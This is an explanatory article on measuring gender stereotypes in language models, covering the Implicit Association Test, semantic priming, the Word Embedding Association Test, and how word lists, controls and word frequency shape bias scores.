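# Measuring gender stereotypes in language models with association and priming tests

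## What association and priming tests measure

Association and priming tests measure how strongly a language model links women and men to stereotyped traits, jobs and interests. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Both kinds of test come from psychology, where researchers time how fast people respond to words and pictures. A model's response time isn't a useful measure of how closely it links two words, so the versions for models use other numbers instead.

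The tests use two groups of words, gender words and stereotype words. Gender words refer to or suggest female or male people, such as *woman*, *father*, *Julia* and *he*. Stereotype words are traits, jobs or interests conventionally tied to women or to men, such as *gentle*, *engineer* and *poetry*. A pair with one word from each group is stereotype-consistent if the words match by convention, like *woman* and *gentle*, and inconsistent if they don't, like *woman* and *engineer*. Association strength is the number a given test uses to measure how closely the two words in a pair are linked.

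### Direct questions and indirect tests

A gender stereotype is a fixed idea about what women or men are like, which people apply to individuals without checking whether it fits them. *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey of the field by Lin and Li (2025), describes stereotypes in general as notions "detached from the actual behaviors or characteristics of individuals". A stereotype can be statistically accurate. Most nurses are women, but *nurse* is still a stereotype word because the problem lies in assuming that a particular nurse must be a woman.

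Direct questions are an unreliable way to detect stereotypes. A person asked "Are women worse at science?" can answer no out of conviction or because no is the acceptable answer. The problem is worse with chat models, since their developers train them to handle such questions well. Lin and Li give the example of "Are men better at leadership?" A model may reject the premise and warn against gender bias but still favour male candidates when a scenario involves a leadership post, in which case its answer to the direct question mostly reflects that training.

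In an indirect test, the subject does a simple task, such as sorting words or finishing a sentence, instead of giving an opinion. Researchers then look for a stereotyped pattern across many answers, which is usually called implicit bias. When applied to people, the term also implies something about the mind. For example, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, describe someone who believes that men and women are equally capable but subconsciously prefers a male doctor. When applied to a model, the term should mean only the pattern on the task.

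### The Implicit Association Test

The best-known indirect test for people is the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced it in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* with a thought experiment. A person has to say "hello" to every male face or name and "goodbye" to every female face or name, as fast as possible. This is easy. Then the rule is reversed for names only, so that "hello" goes with male faces and female names. Most people would slow down a lot or make many mistakes, and the size of the slowdown indicates how strongly they associate names and faces of the same gender in memory.

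The real test replaces the two spoken words with two keys. The 1998 experiments measured attitudes (flowers against insects, for instance, paired with pleasant and unpleasant words), but Greenwald and colleagues noted that other categories would turn the same procedure into a measure of stereotypes. A version for gender and science runs like this:

1. Names appear one at a time. The participant presses the left key for a female name and the right key for a male name.
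2. School subjects appear instead. The left key is for arts, the right key for science.
3. Names and subjects alternate. The left key now serves female names and arts, the right key male names and science.
4. Names appear alone again with the keys swapped, so that male names go left and female names go right.
5. Names and subjects alternate once more. The left key serves male names and arts, the right key female names and science.

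In step 3, stereotype-consistent categories share a key, and in step 5, stereotype-inconsistent categories do. The other steps are practice. The score is the difference in average reaction time between steps 3 and 5. For example, someone who averages 700 milliseconds in step 3 and 850 in step 5 has a score of 150 milliseconds in the stereotyped direction.

Greenwald and colleagues counted any response faster than 300 milliseconds as 300 and any slower than 3,000 as 3,000, because the extremes reflect false starts and lapses of attention. They then took logarithms of the times before averaging them. As a precaution, they also had half the participants do the inconsistent combination first, and the order of the two combinations turned out to be the only procedural choice that substantially affected the results.

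The score combines four associations into a single number, and the strength of each one cannot be recovered from it. A person may be slow in step 5 because they link women strongly with arts, because they link men strongly with science, or for both reasons. The section on checking scores covers a separate dispute about whether the score predicts what people do.

### Semantic priming and spreading activation

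Priming tests also measure associations, but the participant sees one word or picture, the prime, and then responds to another, the target. In semantic priming, people process a target faster when it follows a prime related in meaning.

The standard way to show this is the lexical decision task, in which people see strings of letters and decide as fast as they can whether each is a real word. Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, gave 12 high school students two strings at once, one above the other, and told them to press "yes" only if both were words. Associated pairs such as NURSE and DOCTOR took 855 milliseconds on average. Unassociated pairs such as BREAD and DOCTOR, made by swapping words between the associated pairs, took 940. Eleven of the 12 students were more than 30 milliseconds faster on the associated pairs, even though the task didn't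 require them to think about meaning. Later experiments usually show the words one after the other. The participant first sees *doctor* or an unrelated word like *doctrine*, then judges only *nurse*.

The classic explanation for why *doctor* speeds up responses to *nurse* is spreading activation, a theory of memory that Collins and Loftus set out in 1975. As *Spreading activation in nonverbal memory networks* summarises it, concepts are nodes in a network, joined by links of different strengths. *Raspberry*, for example, has a strong link to *blackberry* and a weaker one to *orange*. Activating a node sends activation along its links to neighbouring nodes and then to their neighbours, fading as it goes. *Doctor* therefore partly activates *nurse* before *nurse* appears on the screen, so *nurse* needs less further activation when it does. In a gender test, if *man* passes more activation to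 *engineer* than *woman* does, responses to *engineer* should be faster after *man* than after *woman*.

*The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming* (Mangat, Taikh and colleagues, 2026) reviews two alternative explanations of priming. In one, people use the prime to guess which words are coming. In the other, they recognise the target first and then notice that it fits the prime, which nudges them towards answering "word". Both processes are at least partly strategic, and guessing takes time, by one estimate about 300 milliseconds between the start of the prime and the start of the target. Experimenters who want to measure automatic associations therefore keep the gap short. In a 1996 experiment by Blair and Banaji, participants who deliberately tried to expect the counter-stereotypical gender could not remove the priming effect when the gap was 350 milliseconds, but removed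 it easily when the gap was 2,000 milliseconds.

The dispute matters less for models. A test that simulates priming in a word network calculates spreading activation explicitly, so we know which process produced the score. It is still unclear how the score relates to the model's behaviour.

### Priming gender in people

*Gender Picture Priming* (Lemm, Dabady and Banaji, 2005) reports two gender-priming experiments. In the first, 61 students saw a word for 150 milliseconds, a blank screen for 50 milliseconds, and then a drawing of a man or a woman. They were told to ignore the word and press a key to classify the drawing as masculine or feminine. Some words indicated gender with a suffix (*congresswoman*), while others were associated with a gender only by stereotype (*nurse*, *engineer*).

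After feminine words, the students took 512 milliseconds to classify a woman and 542 to classify a man, a clear priming effect. After masculine words, they took 522 milliseconds to classify a man and 536 to classify a woman, a difference that was not statistically significant. A likely reason is that the masculine words were less strongly gendered than the feminine ones. On a scale from 1 (extremely masculine) to 7 (extremely feminine), the same students rated the masculine words 2.70 and the feminine words 6.26, much further from the midpoint of 4. Word lists for testing language models can have the same imbalance.

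The second experiment used only pictures. Sixty-four students saw them in pairs, some showing men or women and others showing things that have no gender but suggest one, such as an oven mitt or a baseball mitt. Students responded faster to matching pairs even when both pictures showed such things, taking 657 milliseconds compared with 673 for mismatched pairs. The gap was larger for pictures of people, at 613 compared with 640. About half of the students said afterwards that they had some idea of the experiment's purpose, but their priming effects were no different from those of the rest.

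The sixteen-millisecond effect is small, and it does not appear in every experiment. Banaji and Hardin found in 1996 that *mechanic* speeds up responses to *he*. In a more recent experiment, *The influence of gender stereotypical primes on the neural processing*, stereotyped primes sped up responses to female faces but made no reliable difference to responses to pronouns. The choice of target evidently matters, so a null result with one kind of target does not show that the association is missing.

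Lemm and colleagues chose their pictures by having other students sort 900 of them as masculine, feminine or neutral, based on the links "as you believe them to exist in this culture at this time". In both experiments, the primes that participants openly rated as most gendered also tended to produce the strongest priming. So the test picks up knowledge of a stereotype, which people can have without agreeing with it.

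### What replaces reaction time in a language model

Researchers have found four substitutes for reaction time, each of which yields an association strength.

The oldest measure of association is vector similarity. A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, called a word vector or embedding, and related words have vectors that lie close together. The closeness of two vectors serves as the strength of the association between the words. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), modeled on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), compares how close two sets of words are to two other sets.

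A second measure is next-word probability. The tester gives the model a priming sentence and records the probability of each continuation. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) used sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and compared the probabilities of *She* and *He* as the next word. As in Lemm's experiments, the stereotype word is the prime and the gender word is the target. Other tests reverse these roles.

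Forced-choice tests are the closest in spirit to the IAT. In the LLM Word Association Test, a chat model gets a list of words such as *home*, *career*, *art* and *science* and writes one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, beside each. Association strength is how often the model pairs a word with each name.

The fourth measure is how much activation spreads from one word to another in a network built from the model's own answers. The tester collects free association norms, which are the first words the model gives in response to many cue words, and links each cue to its responses. The tester then activates one word and lets the activation spread through the network. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) illustrates the method by activating *woman* and *man* separately and comparing how much activation reaches *doctor*.

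A tester's choice among these methods depends first on access to the model. Vector similarity and next-word probability require numbers from inside the model, which the companies behind many large commercial models do not release. Chen and colleagues could run their probability test only on four open-weight base models, which have published parameters and no chat training yet. For the other five models in their study, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, they had to count the genders in generated text. Forced choice and word networks need only prompts and answers, so they work on almost any model. Abramski and colleagues compare this to how psychologists treat the mind as a black box and study behaviour.

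A model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt. Building an association network also takes many prompts, whereas a forced-choice test can use a short list. *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms* (Abramski, Improta and colleagues, 2025) used about 12,000 cue words with 100 repetitions each, or about 1.2 million prompts per model.

### The shared subtraction

Whatever the reading, the score comes from the same subtraction:

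bias = (mean strength of stereotype-consistent pairs) − (mean strength of inconsistent pairs)

With two gender words and two stereotype words, and s(x, y) for the association strength of a pair, this is

bias = ½[s(woman, gentle) + s(man, engineer)] − ½[s(woman, engineer) + s(man, gentle)]

A positive result means the associations follow the stereotype, a negative result means they go against it, and zero means they favor neither direction on average.

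The score uses a subtraction because raw strengths are hard to interpret. *Man* is a common word, and a model may link it more strongly than *woman* to almost anything. But each word appears once on each side of the minus sign, so if *man* adds the same amount to both of its pairs, that amount cancels. The same goes for a stereotype word with strong links to both genders. The subtraction also cancels skew, a lean of all the stereotype words toward one gender. A model that links both *gentle* and *engineer* more strongly to *man* than to *woman* can therefore score exactly zero.

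The formula works for reaction times with the sign reversed, because a faster response means a stronger link. In the first experiment of Lemm and colleagues, responses averaged 539 milliseconds for inconsistent pairs and 517 for consistent pairs, which gives a score of 22. That score is the average of a 30-millisecond difference for feminine primes and a 14-millisecond difference for masculine primes. Only the difference for feminine primes was statistically significant.

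## Choosing the words and the controls

Testers first choose which words to use, and much of the result depends on this choice. The subtraction in the previous section cancels an unwanted difference between words only when the difference adds the same amount to both of a word's pairs. Other unwanted differences affect the score.

In most tests, the tester picks pairs of words that differ in gender and as little else as possible, then two equally long sets of stereotype words, one female and one male. Abramski and colleagues used five pairs: *woman/man*, *female/male*, *girl/boy*, *mother/father* and *feminine/masculine*. Crossing those ten words with 25 female and 25 male stereotype words gave them 500 combinations, half of them stereotype-consistent. They then compared each stereotype word across the two members of a pair, for example *gentle* after *mother* with *gentle* after *father*,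 which produced 125 differences for each stereotype set.

The pairing matters because comparing *girl* with *man* mixes age with gender. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) tested the effect of shuffling the pairs. They used word vectors trained on *New York Times* articles and looked for the direction that best separates the two words in each pair. With the correct pairs, one direction dominated, with *herself* and *she* at one end and *himself* and *his* at the other. With shuffled pairs, no single direction dominated, and the words at the two ends no longer divided cleanly by gender.

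Using several word pairs also reduces the influence of any one pair's quirks. *Mother* and *father* carry associations with parenthood as well as gender. *Masculine* is nearly circular as a gender word because it means having the qualities people conventionally expect of men. Abramski and colleagues found that *masculine* had strong links to many male traits in every network they built, while *father* had weak ones.

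### Where the lists come from

Antoniak and Mimno traced the origins of 178 word sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences. Researchers also extracted words from the texts under study, picked them by hand, or took them from dictionaries, crowd workers and government statistics. Many papers mixed these sources.

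Words borrowed from the Implicit Association Test have already been used successfully to detect associations in people. A tester who uses them on a language model assumes that they still carry the same associations, and that they carry them in the text the model learned from.

Some trait lists come from research on job advertisements. Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011), in *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, studied masculine-themed and feminine-themed words in recruitment materials. In an earlier thesis, Gaucher (2010) found that advertisements in male-dominated fields favoured words like *challenge*, *analyze* and *lead* over words like *support*, *understand* and *interpersonal*. Abramski and colleagues took all 50 of their trait adjectives from a study of job postings. Such a list suits a test of hiring software, but it is less clearly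 suited to a general test of stereotypes, because people associate women and men with many traits that don't matter in a job advertisement.

A tester can also use employment statistics and call a job female if most of the people in it are women. This looks more objective, but it assumes that stereotypes match the statistics, and a job can be mostly female without anyone thinking of it as women's work. The statistics are also usually American.

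Crowd workers can supply current stereotypes, but they may also add their own prejudices to the word list. Antoniak and Mimno found a published word set for "ugliness" that included *fat* and *wrinkled*.

### Matching the words

Both members of a gender pair should have the same grammatical role. Abramski and colleagues pair *woman* with *man* rather than *sir*, because *sir* is a form of address and appears in different sentences. The stereotype sets should also match grammatically. If one contains mostly adjectives and the other mostly verbs, part of the score may reflect grammar.

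The words also need to be matched for frequency. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) examined GloVe, a widely used set of ready-made word vectors. The 3,000 or so most common words tended to score as male and rarer words as female, whatever they meant. The frequency of the gender words can also distort results. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), when *he* was rare enough in the training text, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*. These results concern word vectors, but common words also have more connections in a word network, and Abramski and colleagues rescale their activation levels to compensate.

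Each word should have one dominant sense. A word network has a single node for *black*, whether it means a colour or a group of people. *Man* is also ambiguous, because it can mean humankind, as in "man's best friend".

Differences in pleasantness between the word sets can also distort the result. If the female set is mostly pleasant words and the male set is not, a model that links women with anything pleasant will appear to hold a stereotype about gentleness or warmth. Abstractness can mislead in a similar way. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) found that the more abstract a single word is, the more it tends to lean male in 11 of the 12 models they measured.

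These last two rules can be taken too far. Warmth is part of the stereotype of women, and words for warmth are pleasant, so a tester who matched the sets perfectly on pleasantness might remove part of the stereotype the test is meant to measure. A sensible compromise is to match the sets where the stereotype allows it and publish ratings of the words where it doesn't.

### A worked example: the 172-word list

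For *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, the same three researchers expanded their list of 50 traits into 172 words on four topics. The new list is one of the larger ones in this kind of work, and checking it word by word shows how hard the rules are to follow.

| Topic | Words per set | Female set, examples | Male set, examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | 25 | gentle, emotional, nag | ambitious, logical, boast |
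| Home and career | 25 | laundry, wedding, birth | office, salary, ceo |
| Art and science | 18 | poetry, dance, pottery | chemistry, equation, logic |
| Professions | 18 | nurse, librarian, technician | surgeon, plumber, pilot |

*Birth* is the clearest problem. Mothers give birth, so a model with no stereotypes should link *birth* to *mother* more strongly than to *father*. That link was one of the strongest in the network built from answers by Mistral, an open-weight model. *Maid* has a similar problem, since the word ordinarily means a female servant. *Parent* causes the opposite error. It is in the female set, but a father is a parent by definition, and several of the networks link the two words strongly. The test counts that link as evidence against a stereotype, although it only reflects what *father* means. The study's effect size is based on ranks, which limits the influence of any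 single extreme pair. Even so, it would be safer not to use *mother* and *father* as primes for the home words.

Some of the professions are doubtful choices for the female set. It includes *technician*, *writer* and *journalist*, whose conventional association with women is weak at best. A technician, for example, may work in a pharmacy or repair boilers. Misclassified words pull the score towards zero. Suppose a model links 14 of the 18 female professions to women by 0.10 each and the other four to men by 0.10 each. The average is about 0.06, but the 14 alone would have given 0.10, so a reader would underestimate how stereotyped the model is.

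The data limited the choice of trait words. Each word had to appear in every network, and *assertive* did not, so the researchers used *assert*. They acknowledge that changing the grammatical category may affect the results. Other traits changed category too. The 2025 list consisted almost entirely of adjectives, while at least 20 of the 50 traits in the new list are nouns or verbs, including *aggression*, *athlete*, *nurture* and *loyalty*. It helps that the two sets of traits contain about the same number of nouns and verbs. But a model may well treat *athlete*, which names a kind of person, differently from *athletic*, which names a quality.

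The female and male trait lists are less evenly matched in pleasantness. *Nag* and *whine* are the only plainly unpleasant female traits, while the male list includes *aggression*, *boast*, *hostility*, *reckless* and *stubborn*. The art and science lists differ in abstractness, since art has concrete words such as *pottery* and *sculpture* and science has abstract ones such as *calculus* and *logic*. Some entries are odd, such as *physic*, an old word for medicine, which was presumably *physics* until software removed the *s* as if it were a plural.

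The list is still useful. *Laundry*, *nurse*, *plumber* and most of the other words are reasonable choices, and because the researchers printed every word, anyone with the networks can drop the doubtful ones and recompute the scores.

### Names or group terms

Instead of *woman* and *man*, a tester can use names like *Julia* and *Ben*. Names don't make it obvious that the test is about gender, which is useful with chat models that have learned to be careful on the subject. But names also suggest age, nationality, ethnicity and class. Antoniak and Mimno cite research in which names and pronouns produced different directions in the word vectors, and sometimes the direction represented age instead of gender. Lists of names can also be badly made. In one published pair of lists, meant to represent Black and white Americans, *harris* appeared in both.

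Group terms have a clearer meaning than names, but a chat model can more easily detect the test's purpose from them, so it makes sense to run both versions. If only the names produce an effect, the tester should check whether a different set of names, matched for age and background, also produces it.

### Neutral words and control prompts

Neutral control words have no conventional gender, and the tester puts them through the same procedure as the test words. If a model links *river* and *Tuesday* to *man* about as strongly as it links *engineer* to *man*, the result for *engineer* is only weak evidence of a stereotype about engineers.

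*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* used human ratings to classify words as male (2 or below), female (6 or above) or neutral (in between). By that standard *art* is neutral, although it is in the female set in the 172-word list and in many other tests. The neutral band is wide, so a word within it can still lean towards one gender.

Prompts need controls for the same reason. If a priming sentence changes the score, any extra sentence might have done the same. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports such a check on ten models. The priming sentence raised the English stereotype score in all ten, by an average of 0.013. A neutral sentence and one with the opposite message changed scores by less than 0.003. The content of the priming sentence therefore mattered, but the effect was very small, and it was statistically significant in only four models when each was tested separately.

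A second control is to reword the question. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight models the same questions in five equivalent wordings, and 17.1% of the answers changed at least once. Some of that could be ordinary randomness, so the study also compared three wordings with three repeats of an identical prompt. The choice of wording changed a model's overall bias score by 5 to 14 percentage points. The ranking of the models mostly stayed the same, which suggests that comparisons between models are more reliable than any one model's score.

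### How much the lists change the result

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history and biography. They took six published word sets meant to represent women and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words. The genres showed no visible difference with some sets and a large one with others, so the scholar's conclusion would have depended on which set they used. One of the six contained *baker*, *nanny*, *librarians* and *socialite*, so it had stereotypes built into its definition of women. Other work shows that a tester can even deliberately choose word sets that reverse a result.

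Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt Antoniak and Mimno's study from its written description, because the original code was not public, and found the same wide scatter between female word sets. Antoniak and Mimno's secondary result was that the more alike two word sets are, the worse the method separates them. On one measure of separation, the replication confirmed this for news and Wikipedia articles but not for book reviews.

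*Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) found that singular gender pairs usually give more repeatable scores than plural ones.

The mix of topics in a test also affects its scores. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) compared two popular sentence-pair tests, StereoSet, which concentrates on personality traits, and CrowS-Pairs, which concentrates on behaviour. Across a group of older models such as BERT, their scores correlated at only 0.325. Correcting faulty sentences raised the correlation to 0.447, and balancing the kinds of stereotype raised it to 0.667. Much of the disagreement evidently came from the difference in topics. A single score that pools traits, jobs and interests therefore depends on how many words of each kind the tester includes.

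Researchers still reuse word lists from earlier studies, often for good reasons. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) reused the words that Bai and colleagues wrote for the LLM Word Association Test. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did too, but kept only the tests that had shown consistent bias in the original study. This selection is fine for testing whether reasoning reduces a known bias, but it would be a poor way to estimate how biased models are overall because it omits the tests that didn't show consistent bias.

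Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where a word list came from, trying at least one alternative list, and publishing every word with the reason for including it. In several of the papers they surveyed, they could not tell which words were used in which experiment.

### Beyond two genders

A design that uses only *woman* and *man* leaves out non-binary people and cannot show whether a model treats transgender women differently from other women. Abramski and colleagues acknowledge the first omission and describe their choice as a simplification for demonstration.

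Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, adapted the word-sorting test to the pair *cisgender* and *transgender*. (A cisgender person's gender matches the sex assigned at birth.) The team drew up a list of prejudices in consultation with transgender people and extracted words they judged clearly positive or negative. They sorted these into eight categories, including appearance, risk and honesty, with 15 positive and 15 negative words in each. In each of 50 rounds, a model received five positive and five negative words and labelled each one *cisgender* or *transgender*.

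The score is the share of negative words among those the model labelled *transgender*, plus the share of positive words among those it labelled *cisgender*, minus 1. If four of five words are negative in the first group and four of five are positive in the second, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the greatest possible bias against transgender people. The seven models' scores were positive in most categories, in both English and Spanish, although every model had responded that assigning traits this way was inappropriate.

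The consultation is an improvement on borrowing a list. But the test measures whether a model associates a group with good or bad qualities, while the tests above measure which jobs or interests it associates with that group. The test still offers only two options, and the two labels are poorly matched because *cisgender* is a rarer and more technical word that appears mostly in discussions of transgender people. Adding *woman* and *man* to both labels would let the test separate the two kinds of bias.

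### Languages with grammatical gender

Translating a word list creates a problem in languages where nouns have a gender. The German for a male engineer is *Ingenieur* and for a female one *Ingenieurin*. If a translator supplies only the first, its closeness to *Mann* (man) is partly due to grammar. Grammar also affects nouns for things. *Kunst* (art) and *Wissenschaft* (science) are both feminine, so both appear with the same articles and pronouns as *Frau* (woman).

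*Global Voices, Local Biases* (Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues, 2023) extended the WEAT to 24 languages. Native speakers corrected machine translations, supplied both gendered forms where they existed, and added five words per category from their own language. The extra forms made some lists longer than others, so the team compared averages instead of sums. In Korean, human translations produced larger effects than machine translations in all six categories. In German, a gender bias was statistically significant with machine-translated words but not with the full human list. The German comparison changed the translations, the gendered forms and the added words at once, so it is unclear how much of the original effect came from grammar.

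## Comparing word vectors

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the standard test of vector similarity, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They applied it to GloVe vectors made from 840 billion words of web text. Each word has a vector of 300 numbers, which depend on the words that appear near it in the text, so words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. If web pages tend to mention weddings in the same contexts as women, the vector for *wedding* will be closer to the vector for *she* than to the one for *he*.

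### How the test works

The WEAT uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths removes the effect of length, so the cosine depends only on their directions. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and negative for vectors that point away from each other.

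The test takes four sets of words. Papers call X and Y the "target" words and A and B the "attribute" words, though this kind of target has nothing to do with the target in a priming test. Suppose X contains career words, Y family words, A male gender words and B female ones. Each word w in X or Y gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

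A positive score means that w lies closer to the male words. The effect size then compares the two sets:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. Here is an example with two career words, two family words and invented similarities:

| Word | Mean similarity to male words | Mean similarity to female words | s |
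|---|---|---|---|
| office | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| salary | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| home | 0.35 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| wedding | 0.28 | 0.38 | −0.10 |

The career words average 0.06 and the family words −0.06, a difference of 0.12. This is exactly twice the score from the shared subtraction in the first section. Like that score, it does not show skew, a problem discussed in the section on scoring female and male stereotypes separately. The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.068, so d is about 1.8.

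By the usual convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. But d measures how cleanly the two sets separate, so it can be large even when the difference between their scores is tiny. If every score in the table were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.8. It can never exceed 2, however strong the associations are. Some researchers divide by the number of words minus one when computing the standard deviation, which lowers d in this example to about 1.5, but papers often omit this detail.

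A permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce the result. It pools the words in X and Y, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recalculates the difference for each split. Caliskan and colleagues use sums instead of means here, so the difference for the original sets is 0.12 − (−0.12) = 0.24. Four words allow six splits, and the other five give 0.12, 0.04, −0.04, −0.12 and −0.24.

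The p-value is the share of splits with a larger difference than the real split. No split has a difference above 0.24, so p is 0. This overstates the evidence, because the real split would have the largest difference by chance one time in six. A safer rule counts the real split too, which gives p = 1/6, or about 0.17. With eight words in each set there are 12,870 splits, so the choice of rule hardly matters.

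Swapping the roles of the sets also changes the result. If the gender words go into X and Y and the career and family words into A and B, the numerator stays the same, but the standard deviation now measures the spread among the gender words. Two testers with identical vectors and words can therefore report different values of d. A published score is hard to interpret unless the paper states which words went into which set.

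### The original gender results

Caliskan and colleagues ran three gender tests, with word lists from earlier Implicit Association Tests. All twelve sets had eight words each.

| X and Y | A and B | People: number | People: d | Word vectors: d | Word vectors: p (rounded up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names | Career and family words | about 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 0.001 |
| Mathematics and arts words | Male and female terms | about 28,000 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
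| Science and arts words | Male and female terms | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 0.01 |

All three associations ran in the stereotyped direction. The WEAT's d and p describe variation among words, while those of the human studies describe variation among people. The two columns of effect sizes are therefore on different scales, and the first row does not show that the vectors were more than twice as biased as people.

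The lists also have flaws of the kind described in the previous section. The science set, which Caliskan and colleagues (2016) print in full in a draft, includes *Einstein*, which should lie close to *he* because Einstein was a man. *Shakespeare*, in the arts set, should also lie close to *he*, which shifts the result in the opposite direction.

A second method in the paper scores one word at a time. It uses the same subtraction as s(w, A, B) but divides the result by the standard deviation of the word's similarities to all the gender words. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupations this way and found a correlation of 0.90 between the scores and the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. The vectors therefore contained fairly accurate information about the share of women in each job, so a high score for *nurse* is not enough to tell whether the vectors reflect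 a stereotype or the actual share of women in nursing.

The draft also reports the same tests on a second set of vectors, which another program, word2vec, learned from Google News. All the effects were again large and statistically significant, and the occupations' gender scores correlated at 0.88 across the two sets. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from GloVe alone. However, the results come from text more than a decade old and a type of vector that newer language models have mostly replaced.

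### Word frequency and vector length

The cosine discards vector length. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that this can make a neutral word look gendered.

Their argument concerns GloVe and the main version of word2vec, and it assumes that the vectors reproduce the statistics of the training text perfectly. Under that assumption, a word that the text links equally to *he* and *she* has the same inner product with both. But the cosine divides each inner product by the length of the gender word's vector, which depends on how common the gender word is. The cosines therefore differ if *he* and *she* differ in frequency.

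Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 4 and an inner product of 6 with both gender words. If the vector for *she* has length 5 and the vector for *he* has length 6, the cosines are 6/20 = 0.30 and 6/24 = 0.25. The neutral word leans 0.05 towards women, about as much as some words in the worked example leaned in either direction.

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this often makes little difference to gender tests, because the words in pairs like *man* and *woman* are about equally common in most collections of text. Sets such as pleasant and unpleasant words lack this natural balance. For gender tests, researchers can address the problem by checking how often each word in a pair appears in the training text, if the developers have released it.

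Their other objection is that a tester can choose gender words to get a desired result. With only one word each in X and Y, the standard deviation is always half the distance between the two scores, so d is always either 2 or −2. They compared *door* with *curtain*, two words that should have no gender:

| Gender words | Difference | d | p | Verdict on *door* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more male than *curtain* |
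| girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| woman, man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more female than *curtain* |

The p-values make the demonstration look stronger than it is. Two words can be split in only two ways, so p can only be 0 or 0.5, and if the real split were included in the count, p could never be below 0.5. A careful tester would use larger sets. The change of direction is a more serious problem, because *masculine* and *man* should give the same result. Antoniak and Mimno's comparison of female word sets shows that longer, published lists can also give conflicting results.

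Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a replacement, the relational inner product association. The tester subtracts one vector from the other in each gender pair, such as *man* minus *woman*, and finds the main direction that these differences share. A word's score is the inner product of its vector with that direction, without dividing by the length of the word's vector. A counterpart to this score can be calculated from word counts in the training text, so testers can compare the two to see whether training added bias. Word2vec exaggerated the gender of stereotyped words such as *nurse*, but on average it did not make most words more gendered than they were in the text.

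### Tracing a score to documents

A WEAT score summarises a large amount of text. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) worked out which documents contribute most to the score.

Brunet and colleagues defined a document's contribution as the effect size with the document in the training text minus the effect size without it. Retraining the vectors without each article in a newspaper archive, one at a time, is infeasible, so they estimated how far each deletion would move the vectors of the WEAT words, holding the rest of the GloVe model fixed, and recomputed the effect size from the moved vectors. To check the estimates, they deleted groups of documents and retrained. The estimated and actual changes matched almost perfectly (r² of at least 0.985).

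In word vectors trained on 20 years of *New York Times* articles, the science and arts test gave an average effect size (d) of 1.14. Deleting a selected 0.07% of the articles reversed its sign. In word2vec, using the same lists to delete fewer than 1% of the articles cut the effect size from 1.35 to 0.11. Random deletions almost never made a significant difference.

Most of the influential articles make intuitive sense. Obituaries of male scientists and a report on 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men, raised the score. An article about the gender pay gap in astronomy lowered it. Some of the most influential articles used synonyms instead of the test's science and arts words, so counting how often the test words appear together would have missed them.

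Many of the influential articles dealt with astronomy or contained *hers*, and *astronomy* and *hers* were the rarest words in their sets. A rare word's vector depends on few passages, so a small deletion can move it a long way, and each word has a lot of weight in a set of eight. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that a thousand or so articles are responsible for the stereotype. A tester should drop rare words, or at least check whether the result holds without them.

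The effect size also varies by chance, because training starts from random numbers. Across training runs with different random starts, the effect size had a standard deviation of 0.124 for the same *New York Times* text and 0.150 for Simple English Wikipedia. Researchers who compare two sets of vectors using one training run each can mistake this noise for a difference in bias.

### When a word has more than one vector

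GloVe gives *will* one vector, whether it is a verb, a legal document or a man's name. Newer models, including BERT, ELMo, the early GPT models and today's chat models, compute a new vector each time a word appears, based on the surrounding sentence. The WEAT formula needs one vector per word, so testers using these models first have to decide which sentences to use.

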